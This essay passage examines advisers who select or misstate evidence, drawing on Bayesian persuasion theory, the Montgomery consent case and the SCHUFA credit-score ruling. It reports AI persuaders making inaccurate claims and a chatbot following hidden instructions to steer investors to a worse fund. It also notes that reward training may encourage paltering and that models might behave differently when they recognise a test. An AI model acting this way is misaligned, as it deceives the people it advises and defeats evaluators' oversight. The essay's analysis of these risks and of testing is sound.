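Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a language model can state falsehoods, whether or not anyone intended it to. In the 2025 political experiments, fact-checking rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate. Listeners are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship).

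False claims were probably more a by-product of making many claims than the reason the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Without commitment, the prosecutor can say anything. The judge still starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 0.5. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that an adviser cannot persuade a rational decider if he always wants the same action and nobody can check his claims. If some message led to more convictions, the prosecutor would send it about every defendant, so it would carry no information. The judge therefore ignores him and acquits everyone. The conviction rate falls from 60% to 0%, which hurts the prosecutor, but the judge is still right 70% of the time.

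*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that unverifiable talk can still be informative, though vague, if the two sides' interests partly agree. In its best-known example, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The decider wants to choose that number, and the adviser wants her to choose one that is higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. When the number is exactly 0.3, he wants her to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both. He therefore prefers 0.15 when the number is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. If the fixed amount is 0.25 or more, he can tell her nothing about the number that she should believe.

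Now suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and can prove it, but may stay silent. He proves guilt in 300 cases out of 1,000. In the others he has nothing helpful to show, so the judge takes his silence as a sign of innocence. She convicts 30% of defendants and is right every time. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed the general argument. A seller with the best product proves its quality. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the seller with the next best product has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on down to the worst.

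The argument works only if the judge knows that the prosecutor has the evidence. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that an adviser can hide bad news if he might not have any news. Suppose that in a different group of 1,000 defendants, 700 are guilty, and the prosecutor finds proof of the truth for half of the guilty and half of the innocent. He presents the 350 proofs of guilt and withholds the 150 proofs of innocence. He therefore says nothing about 350 guilty people, for whom he found no proof, and all 300 innocent ones. Since 54% of these 650 people are guilty, the judge convicts them too, and she is right in 70% of all 1,000 cases. If he had also disclosed the proofs of innocence, she would have been right in 85%.

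AI summaries create the same difficulty. If a summary of an asylum interview doesn't mention an arrest, the claimant may never have described one, or the tool may have left it out. References to the transcript would let the official verify the statements in the summary, bringing them closer to provable evidence, but wouldn't show whether the tool had left anything out.

### Whose aim does the adviser serve?

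The judge can work out what to expect from the prosecutor because she knows he wants convictions. But several parties can set a chatbot's aim. Park distinguishes the vendor that trains the model, the organisation that writes the model's instructions and connects it to the organisation's systems, and the user who asks the question. The organisation can change the instructions but usually cannot undo the vendor's training.

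To measure how far this training limits advice, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or halt production and find the source. GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option that fitted their vendors' stated values, such as safety or honesty, in all 50 replies to every dilemma. Park then added a sentence about shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. GPT-5 mini changed its majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases (25%), and Claude changed its in one (1.7%).

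Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is an open model, so it could be tested before and after the training that gives a model its values and teaches it to follow instructions. Before this training, business pressure reversed the recommendation in 20 of the 30 cases where the model had at first favoured the safer or more honest option. Afterwards, it did so in 5 of 57. The training also changed how the model ranked five groups affected by a decision. The earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%, while the later version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Park concludes that when a firm chooses a vendor, it partly decides which trade-offs it can still make.

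The untrained model's choices were close to even overall, but that may reflect poor understanding of the questions more than impartiality. An adviser that won't recommend ignoring contamination to satisfy impatient shareholders may also just be giving good advice. But a manager who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how much of it comes from the facts of the case and how much from the vendor's training.

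These limits didn't protect the investors. GPT-5 mini never changed its recommendation under pressure in Park's dilemmas about honesty, but in the investment experiment it followed hidden instructions to steer people towards a worse fund. Greubel and colleagues note that EU investment law already forbids firms to reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. They want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product.

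Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that if both sides of a dispute rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that build them could also influence the outcome deliberately, by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. A model might even acquire aims that nobody chose for it. None of these experiments tests for that, because the researchers assigned every persuader its aim.

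An honest adviser can be useless to a judge who is unsure of the adviser's aim. Suppose she thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest or to report everyone as guilty. After a report of guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46, so she acquits. She should convict on such a report only if the chance that the adviser is honest is at least 4/7, or 57%. If she overestimates that chance, she may follow an adviser she should have ignored.

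### When the judge is wrong about the signal

So far the judge has always known the rule behind the reports or been able to work it out. Users of AI systems know less. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, but they don't cover how often a particular system will recommend the worse of two funds, or what a bank has added to its instructions. Greubel and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act generally requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but not which objective its recommendations serve.

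Suppose the judge believes that the prosecutor is using his best signal from the original example, which reports all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent as guilty. He actually reports everyone as guilty. She thinks each defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so she convicts all 1,000. Only 300 of them are guilty, so she is right 30% of the time. If she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70% of the time.

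A much smaller error is enough to make her worse off, because the prosecutor's best signal already leaves her with no gain from his reports. Suppose an update raises the share of innocent people reported as guilty from 43% to 50%, and nobody tells her. She then convicts 300 guilty and 350 innocent defendants, and is right 65% of the time.

A judge who saw many cases might notice that something was wrong. If the signal were the one she expected, ten reports of guilt in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But an adviser can report guilt at the usual rate and still make his reports worthless. If he draws lots to report 60% of 1,000 defendants as guilty, she convicts 180 guilty people and 420 innocent ones, and acquits 280 innocent people and 120 guilty ones. She is right 46% of the time, and she could discover this only by learning the truth in some of the cases.

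| What the prosecutor does | What the judge believes | Conviction rate | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to his best signal | The truth | 60% | 70% |
| Makes claims that nobody can check | The truth | 0% | 70% |
| Proves guilt or stays silent | The truth | 30% | 100% |
| Reports half of the innocent as guilty | That he uses his best signal | 65% | 65% |
| Reports 60% as guilty by lot | That he uses his best signal | 60% | 46% |
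| Reports everyone as guilty | That he uses his best signal | 100% | 30% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow's guarantee that the decider is no worse off on average therefore depends on the assumption that she knows how the adviser's signal works. The guarantee still holds if the adviser can't commit to a signal in advance, and even if he can lie, as long as she understands what he is doing. It fails if she trusts a signal that is less reliable than she thinks. Her right to refuse doesn't help then, because she sees no reason to use it.

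The investment experiment resembles the case of the drawn lots. The chatbot promoted a fund chosen at random, so its recommendation was no guide to which fund was better. An investor who knew this would have ignored it, but most investors followed it. When the groups steered toward the better and worse funds are weighted equally, 60.8% of investors with the neutral chatbot chose the better fund, compared with 63.7% of those without advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A bank that always promoted the worse fund would do much more damage, since only about 35% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

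### Testing the adviser

There is a serious case that AI advisers could meet these assumptions better than people do. Little is skeptical that models based on commitment explain much about political campaigns, partisan media or lobbying. A human prosecutor can promise to follow a rule, but nobody can test him by giving him the same case a thousand times, because he would remember it and might behave better while being watched. A company can copy an AI system, keep the copy unchanged and run it on as many cases as it likes.

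Such tests can be quite precise. Suppose a court tests the judge's AI adviser on 1,000 old cases in which the defendant was certainly innocent. If it reports 43% of the defendants as guilty, its true error rate on cases of that kind is very likely within about 3 points of 43%. The court could also change one detail at a time, such as who pays for the advice, to see whether the recommendation changes. Smaller tests are less precise. When all 50 replies to a prompt were the same, Park calculated that the true probability of that reply might still be as low as 93%.

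But the test has to cover the system people use, including its instructions. Before their experiment, Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better for 1,000 randomly chosen investment amounts, and it was right 99% of the time. When the same model had a hidden instruction to promote the worse fund, investors who used it chose the better one only 34% of the time. A bank could have truthfully published the 99% figure while giving customers the chatbot with the hidden instruction. Outside evaluators would therefore need to see the deployed instructions as well as the model, and to repeat the test after each update.

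Tests also need cases with known answers. These are easy to produce for two funds with fixed fees but much harder for asylum claims, where an official may never learn whether she decided correctly. A model might also respond differently if it could recognise a test, so test cases would have to look like ordinary ones.

When the right answer can be calculated, checking the advice itself may be simpler. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product that never pays more than another with equivalent benefits, unless the firm documents a reason specific to the client. Anyone with the fee schedules could enforce this rule without knowing how the chatbot works or what it was told. The rule would not help with choices between funds that differ in risk, where the better one depends on the client.

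## A patient told only some of the risks: is a choice made on selected facts one's own?

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a molecular biology graduate with insulin-dependent diabetes, accepted her obstetrician's advice to give birth vaginally. The final decision was hers, and the hospital would have given her a caesarean section if she had asked for one. But the obstetrician, Dina McLellan, had not told her that diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. Her son's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy. Mrs Montgomery sued the health board and lost twice in the Scottish courts before winning in the UK Supreme Court, where Kerr and Reed (2015) gave the main judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*.

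The investors who followed the chatbot had all the relevant facts in front of them, but Mrs Montgomery lacked one that would probably have changed her decision.

### What the doctor left out

Babies of diabetic mothers tend to be large, especially around the shoulders. In shoulder dystocia, the head comes out but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Staff can free about 70% of these babies by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, they may have to push the head back in for an emergency caesarean or cut through the joint at the front of the pelvis. The mother bleeds heavily in about 11% of cases. The nerves of the baby's arm are injured in about 1 in 500 cases, and lack of oxygen causes cerebral palsy or death in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

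Dr McLellan accepted that 9–10% was a high risk. She didn't mention it to her patients because she considered the chance of a grave injury to the baby very small, and because she expected it to change their decisions. If she mentioned it, she believed, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", and she thought caesareans were not in mothers' interests.

She also influenced which measurements were taken and which options Mrs Montgomery heard about. The doctor decided against an ultrasound scan at 38 weeks because earlier scans had made Mrs Montgomery anxious about the baby's size. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg, but she estimated 3.9 kg. In making that estimate, she ignored a 10% margin of error either way and assumed a birth five days before the date she had planned. She later accepted that using the right date would have put the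 estimate above 4 kg. The baby weighed 4.25 kg.

Mrs Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Dr McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk if her patient had asked "specifically about exact risks". Instead, she advised Mrs Montgomery that she would be able to deliver vaginally and they would switch to a caesarean if difficulties arose during labour.

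Dr McLellan said nothing false about shoulder dystocia, because she did not mention it. Her reassurance about a caesarean is harder to judge, because a caesarean can resolve many difficulties in labour, but shoulder dystocia appears only once the baby's head is coming out. When it happened, she decided she had no option but to complete the delivery.

### The test of material risk

The Scottish courts had mainly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would accept the silence as proper, and some expert witnesses did. The courts recognised that doctors had a duty to answer specific questions truthfully, but held that expressing general worries did not count as asking one.

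Kerr and Reed rejected this approach. They held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure that the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk does not by itself decide whether it is material. They cited an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye, which mattered more than usual because the patient was already blind in the other.

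Doctors may still withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously damage her health. But Kerr and Reed warned that this exception does not let doctors prevent a choice they consider unwise. The judges concluded that Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean, and that her son would then have been born unharmed.

The judgment establishes what a doctor must disclose, not whether the patient's choice was her own. In a separate opinion in *Montgomery*, Lady Hale quoted the legal scholar Jonathan Herring's point that a patient may know enough to consent to a procedure even though her doctor has done too little to protect her right to decide for herself.

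### Why the choice might not be hers

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of personal autonomy, the ideal that people should make their own lives. According to Philopedia's summary of his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Nobody coerced Mrs Montgomery, so whether her choice was independent in Raz's sense depends on whether Dr McLellan manipulated her.

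*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reports that Robert Noggle sorts the main definitions of manipulation into three groups: influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, pressure that falls short of coercion, and trickery. Dr McLellan did not bypass her patient's reasoning, since Mrs Montgomery could think clearly about what she had heard, and there is little sign of pressure. Trickery fits better, though if the doctor tricked her, she did so only by staying silent.

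Susser and colleagues propose a more exact version of the trickery view. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Dr McLellan's silence was deliberate, and Mrs Montgomery did not know about it. It is less clear that the doctor exploited a weakness, unless a patient's ignorance of obstetrics counts as one.

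If this was manipulation, Susser and colleagues would say that it harmed Mrs Montgomery's autonomy in two ways. It could lead her to act towards ends she had not chosen, and for reasons that were not authentically her own. A safe birth was her own goal, but she chose this method partly because she believed it was safe, and her doctor had withheld evidence against that belief.

The doctor's intention matters, as a variation on Mrs Montgomery's case shows. Suppose Dr McLellan had given all her patients a leaflet listing every important risk, and the page on shoulder dystocia had fallen out of one copy. The patient who received that copy would have known no more than Mrs Montgomery did and would probably have made the same decision, but nobody would have been steering her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes Raz's account as deeply relational, which can mean, as in this example, that a person's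 autonomy depends on how other people treat her as well as on what she knows. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) uses a similar idea, which he calls social autonomy, to explain what is wrong with indoctrination.

The missing page would still be a serious problem for anyone who cares about control, because in both cases the patient would have believed the same thing whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

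### Misleading people with true statements

An adviser can mislead someone without lying by saying nothing, or by saying something true that creates a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls the second method paltering and distinguishes it from lying and omission. Dr McLellan's silence about shoulder dystocia was an omission. Her reassurance about a caesarean is closer to paltering, but paltering requires an intention to mislead, and the courts did not find that she meant it to mislead.

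In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer represented a housing developer but planned to use the land commercially. When the seller asked about the planned use, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with true but misleading statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

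| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. Sellers earned real money for a higher price, and the rules set the price halfway between the two sides' figures. The buyer always wrote down $60 million, so a seller who gave the average figure after a palter would have earned about $1.80 less, out of roughly $9.40, than one who gave the average figure after the truth.

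Before they learned the buyer's plan, sellers in all three groups trusted the buyer about equally. Afterwards, they rated the truthful buyer's honesty at 6.0 out of 7, the palterer's at 3.0 and the liar's at 2.3. People therefore judge a palter much as they judge a lie once they discover it, but they may never discover it.

The experiment was small and had no group in which the buyer said nothing, so it does not show how well silence like Dr McLellan's works. Rogers and colleagues expected omission to be less effective, because it succeeds only if the other person already has a false belief or fails to ask. They cite an earlier experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never heard about the fault, but sellers were much more likely to admit it when asked. By her own account, Dr McLellan would also have disclosed the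 risk if asked.

Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors, and researchers have challenged her data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors state who collected the data, three of the four say she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

### Is all evidence selected?

One reply is that every adviser selects which facts to give. No doctor can list everything that might go wrong, and a patient given such a list would struggle to find the risks that mattered. If selection alone stopped a choice from being one's own, nobody who relied on an adviser would make their own choices.

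Kerr and Reed accept that doctors cannot avoid selecting what to tell patients. They say that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by bombarding the patient with technical information she cannot be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. Their test of material risk is itself a rule for selecting facts. Under that test, a doctor mentions a risk because the patient would care about it. Dr McLellan left the risk out for the same reason, and that kind of selection is avoidable.

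The line is harder to draw when there is no agreed list of relevant facts. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous blogger who builds AI tools for government, gives the example of sorting public responses to a proposed policy into themes. Several summaries of the same responses can be correct but slanted differently, and the one officials read affects which policies look reasonable to them. Officials who sort the responses by hand also have to choose a slant. A neutral summary may therefore not exist, but an official can still ask how the summary was made and read some of the responses herself.

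### Can the patient allow for the selection?

A decider who knows how her adviser selects can correct for it, as the judge did with the prosecutor's investigation. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that her pregnancy carries some serious risk she has not heard of, and that doctors mention such risks nine times in ten. If her doctor mentions none, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

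If she knew that this doctor never mentions such risks, she would learn nothing from his silence, and her estimate would stay at 0.5. She would have a strong reason to ask questions or see another doctor.

This reply is sound, but it requires the patient to know more than the general fact that doctors leave things out. Knowing about the bank's bonus, for example, did not noticeably protect the investors. Susser and colleagues similarly argue, about privacy notices, that telling people someone is manipulating them does not neutralise the influence. They would also need to know who is doing it, how and why.

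A patient who fully understands the selection rule still doesn't know the fact that was left out. The patient in the example knows that she should worry, but not whether the danger is to her or to the baby, or whether a caesarean would avoid it.

### Can a good adviser choose the facts for her?

Dr McLellan believed she was protecting her patients from unnecessary surgery. An adviser with good judgment might help people reach their own goals more often by leaving out facts that would frighten them into a mistake. On this argument, leaving out such facts serves the patient's autonomy.

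The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes it will be good for her. Its examples of interference include withholding information the person has a right to. Dr McLellan's policy closely fits this description, given the motives she describes.

The doctor had to decide what was good for Mrs Montgomery, and medical training does not settle that. Patients differ in how much they care about giving birth naturally, and some do not care at all. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale wrote that the doctor's view did not look like a purely medical judgment and seemed to treat vaginal delivery as in some way morally preferable. Mrs Montgomery could not object to this view because she did not know that it had affected what the doctor told her.

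Kerr and Reed point out that a doctor can explain why she prefers one treatment after making sure that the patient knows the considerations on each side. Dr McLellan could have done this. Good reasons against caesareans might have persuaded some patients. If her reasons would have persuaded almost nobody, as she expected, that is some evidence that her patients' aims differed from hers.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulating a person does harm even when it is done purely for her benefit, because it damages the way she reaches her decision, whatever the result. They allow that a large enough benefit can justify the harm, for example when manipulating someone is the only way to save her life. This seems reasonable, but an adviser could exaggerate the benefit to justify manipulation. The Supreme Court's narrow health exception leaves less room for that.

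### Does she remain responsible?

The last reply is that Mrs Montgomery did decide, because she weighed her doctor's advice and accepted it. People cannot disown a decision every time they learn that the advice was incomplete. An official who signs a refusal after reading only a summary of the asylum interview is answerable for the refusal, especially if she could have read the transcript.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019), a response to Susser and his co-authors, argues that someone can be manipulated and fully autonomous at once. Klenk and Hancock imagine an app that helps its users question social expectations and act only on goals they endorse. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She responds to reasons and endorses her new life on reflection, yet the app seems to have an overpowering influence on her.

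The example is not decisive. Cordula chose the app for this purpose and knows what it does, so if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the app may not be manipulating her. But Klenk and Hancock are right that someone who responds to reasons can still be under another person's influence. Mrs Montgomery responded well to the reasons she had, but her doctor had told her only some of the risks.

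A person can therefore be responsible for a decision without fully controlling it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Mrs Montgomery made the decision, but Dr McLellan had much of the real authority over it. Holding the patient responsible for choosing on the evidence she had does not make the doctor any less responsible for limiting that evidence. Kerr and Reed expect patients to accept responsibility for risks they have chosen to run, and that is only fair if somebody has told them what the risks are.

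### Three tests of the same choice

These arguments suggest three tests of whether a choice made on selected facts is the decider's own. She might need to know that someone left out relevant facts, to be willing to endorse the rule for leaving them out, or to have been able to get them herself. The results differ across Mrs Montgomery's case and three imagined variations on it.

| Situation | Did she know facts were missing? | Would she endorse the rule? | Could she have obtained them? |
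|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor hides the risk so that the patient will not ask for a caesarean | No | No | Only by asking the right question |
| The doctor says openly that she does this | Yes | No | Yes, by asking |
| The doctor hides the risk to help a patient who wants to avoid surgery and knows that she panics at statistics | No | Perhaps | Only by asking the right question |
| The patient chooses a screening test whose laboratory reports only treatable conditions and deletes the rest | Yes | Yes | No |

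In the first row, which is what happened, the choice clearly fails the first two tests. The third is more difficult. Dr McLellan would have answered a specific question, and Mrs Montgomery's mother and sister were both general practitioners, so she could also have asked medically trained people whom the doctor did not control. Kerr and Reed nevertheless called it unreal to expect questions from a patient who may not know there is anything to ask about. The patients who most need the information are the least able to ask for it, because they know the least.

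If the doctor announces her policy, as in the second row, the patient can look for the missing risks herself, as people often do when they are told that information is being withheld. The patient would still reject the policy, but it no longer has much power over her.

The third row describes an adviser with good aims. The patient might thank her doctor for keeping the figure from her, and if endorsement is what matters, the choice could be her own even though she did not know about the omission. But whether she endorses it might depend on how the birth went. The trial judge in the Montgomery case had serious reservations about how far hindsight had affected the mother's evidence, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on the doctor's prediction of what she would have chosen. If courts struggle to establish what a patient would have wanted after the event, an adviser who predicts it beforehand,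 and hopes she would approve, is not a reliable judge.

Klenk and Hancock identify a deeper problem with endorsement. Whenever someone endorses something, we can ask whether her grounds for endorsing it were her own, then ask the same about those grounds, and so on without end. For example, a patient who had heard only good things about her doctor's methods might endorse a rule she would otherwise reject.

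A doctor can usually ask instead of guessing. Under Kerr and Reed's rule, a doctor need not tell a patient about risks if she makes it clear that she does not want to discuss them. The doctor in the third row could ask her patient whether she wants the figures. If the patient says no, she has adopted the selection rule herself, and she knows that she can change her mind.

In the fourth row, the choice passes the first two tests and fails the third. The patient wanted the laboratory to delete some of the results, so it seems strange to say that the deletion alone makes the decision not her own. Access to the missing facts is therefore not always necessary. It is most valuable when the decider cannot be sure what rule the adviser follows or whether she would accept it, as is usual with an unfamiliar adviser. Even then, she needs some sign that there is something to look for. Access also would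 not have given her the results of the 38-week scan, because nobody performed it.

### When an AI system selects the facts

AI systems can make a selection harder to notice. Susser and colleagues observe that once people are used to a technology, they stop paying attention to it and focus on what it displays. They wrote about websites and smartphones, but an official who reads AI summaries every day may also forget that they are selections. She would then fail the first test even though her training had covered it.

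Their definition of manipulation also requires an intention, which is sometimes missing. A company that instructs a chatbot to promote a fund is using it to manipulate customers. But if a summarising tool leaves out a claimant's arrest by chance, nobody has manipulated the official, who is like the patient whose leaflet lost a page. The claimant is no better off because the omission was accidental, and a safeguard that applied only to deliberate steering would miss it.

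Training may also make language models more likely to mislead without anyone intending it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats paltering as one form of indifference to truth, along with empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. It argues that rewarding models for answers that people rate highly can encourage this behaviour. The models it compared, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so its measurements may not hold for current ones.

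Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, examines choices that change the course of a life, such as a career. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person confronts such a choice as her own, and drifting, in which circumstances or procedures carry her along. An AI system that ranks careers or assesses a person's suitability can leave her free to accept or refuse while making one future look like the only realistic one. Ji calls this the illusion of opting and argues that it can arise even when there are many options.

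Mrs Montgomery's decision resembles drifting in some ways. By the 36-week appointment, Dr McLellan had arranged to induce labour. Mrs Montgomery could have had a caesarean if she had asked, but she testified that she was "not arrogant enough to demand" one that nobody had offered. Ji's argument is philosophical, with no data on how often AI advice has this effect. It may also apply too widely, because parents, teachers and employers also make some futures look more realistic than others.

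Ji also criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI system. Mrs Montgomery both made the decision and had to live with the result, but a judge, doctor or caseworker decides about someone else. In such cases, Ji argues, the person affected needs room to understand and question the decision, even when the professional exercises sound judgment.

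## A credit score treated as the decision: the SCHUFA judgment

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. The bank obtained a credit score for her from SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency, and turned her down. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

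The woman, called OQ in the court papers, complained to the data protection regulator of the state of Hesse and went to court when it refused to act. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21. The judges had to decide whether SCHUFA could rely on the fact that someone else made the final decision.

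### Article 22 and the signature at the bank

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU reads the right as a general prohibition, so the prohibition applies even if the person never objects.

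There are three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation responsible, if national or EU law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, she must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

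*CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. If a loan officer looks at a score and signs the refusal, the bank's decision is not solely automated. SCHUFA's calculation of the score is fully automated, but SCHUFA said it decided nothing. On this reading, Article 22 covered neither step, even if the officer refused everyone with a low score.

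The same division of work would have left OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have had to give her one, because it had made no decision. The bank might have had to, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

### What the court decided

The judges held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The judges relied on this finding to show that the calculation significantly affected applicants.

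The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the judges warned, companies could get round Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another act on it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another.

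The court came close to asking who has real authority. The bank had the right to decide throughout, but the court looked at what determined the outcome and put duties on SCHUFA, which supplied the information. SCHUFA must fit within one of the exceptions, provide the safeguards and explain the score. The judgment helps the applicant, who might discover from the explanation that SCHUFA has recorded a debt she never had, but it does not require the loan officer to know anything more about her.

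The judgment's reasoning could extend well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a legal news item, reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for other people's decisions. But the reasoning is harder to apply to a written summary. A score comes with a cut-off, so a court can see whether refusals follow it. If a summary of an asylum interview leaves out an arrest, the omission may decide the claim, but the summary contains no recommendation for the official to follow.

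### How strong is "strongly"?

The English text of the judgment describes the score's influence in terms of varying strength. The lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role", and refusal follows "in almost all cases". In German, the language of the case, "strongly" and "determining" are both *maßgeblich*, which can mean anything from "significant" to "decisive". Soon after the ruling, Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

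One possible measure is the share of outcomes that follow the score. Another is how many outcomes would change if the score were different and everything else in the file stayed the same. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose three banks each receive applications from 100 people with low scores.

| How the bank decides | Applicants it refuses | Applicants it would refuse if the same files showed good scores |
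|---|---|---|
| Officers sign whatever the score suggests | 95 | 5 |
| Officers check income and debts themselves | 95 | 92 |
| Officers weigh the score against other facts | 50 | 5 |

The first two banks refuse equally many low-scoring applicants, so the first measure is the same for both. But 90 people at the first bank are refused a loan because of their low score, compared with only three at the second, where the officers would have refused nearly all the low-scoring applicants anyway. At the third bank, half of the low-scoring applicants get their loans, so one could not say that refusal follows in almost all cases, but 45 people are still refused because of their score.

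Changing the score is therefore the better test of influence. A bank could give its officers copies of old files with some of the scores altered, although officers who knew about the test might check more carefully. It could also compare past applicants just above and just below its cut-off. If their finances are similar but the refusal rate jumps from 20% to 95%, the score probably caused the jump. Neither method proves what happened in a particular case, and applicants do not have the files needed to use either one.

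The Wiesbaden court had some of this better evidence. *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, PayTechLaw's survey of the German case law, reports that the court had observed lenders refusing applicants with low scores even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile.

### A lender who has good reasons to agree

A lender may follow a score because it is accurate. SCHUFA gave OQ a score of 85.96%, which roughly means that 86 in 100 people like her would repay. Suppose a bank earns €500 on a €5,000 loan if the customer repays and loses the full €5,000 if she does not. The bank needs a repayment probability of about 91% to break even. At 85.96%, it would lose an average of €272 per loan, so an officer who knows only the score is right to refuse.

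The CJEU's test still covers this officer, because it depends on how much the lender relies on the score, not on how good the score is. That may seem perverse, since a bank could escape Article 22 by letting its officers follow their hunches, which might make its decisions less accurate and more prejudiced.

The test still allows lenders to rely on an accurate score if an exception applies and safeguards are in place. These conditions are justified even when the score is accurate, because a score describes a group, and most people in OQ's group would repay. She had no record of missed payments and had met her mortgage commitments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press report. If those facts raised her probability of repaying to 95%, the bank in the example would expect to earn €225 by lending to her. The right to contest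 the decision gives her a chance to present those facts.

The test should not cover an officer who checks the applicant's income and debts and would have refused anyway, like most officers at the second imaginary bank.

### How national courts have applied the test

The Wiesbaden court gave its own judgment on 19 November 2025. TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. But PPC Land reports that the bank requested a score for every application, using a SCHUFA scorecard developed for this type of loan. The judges held that this reliance was enough for Article 22 to apply, whether or not other factors also affected the result. They ordered the regulator to take measures of its choice against SCHUFA and allowed an appeal.

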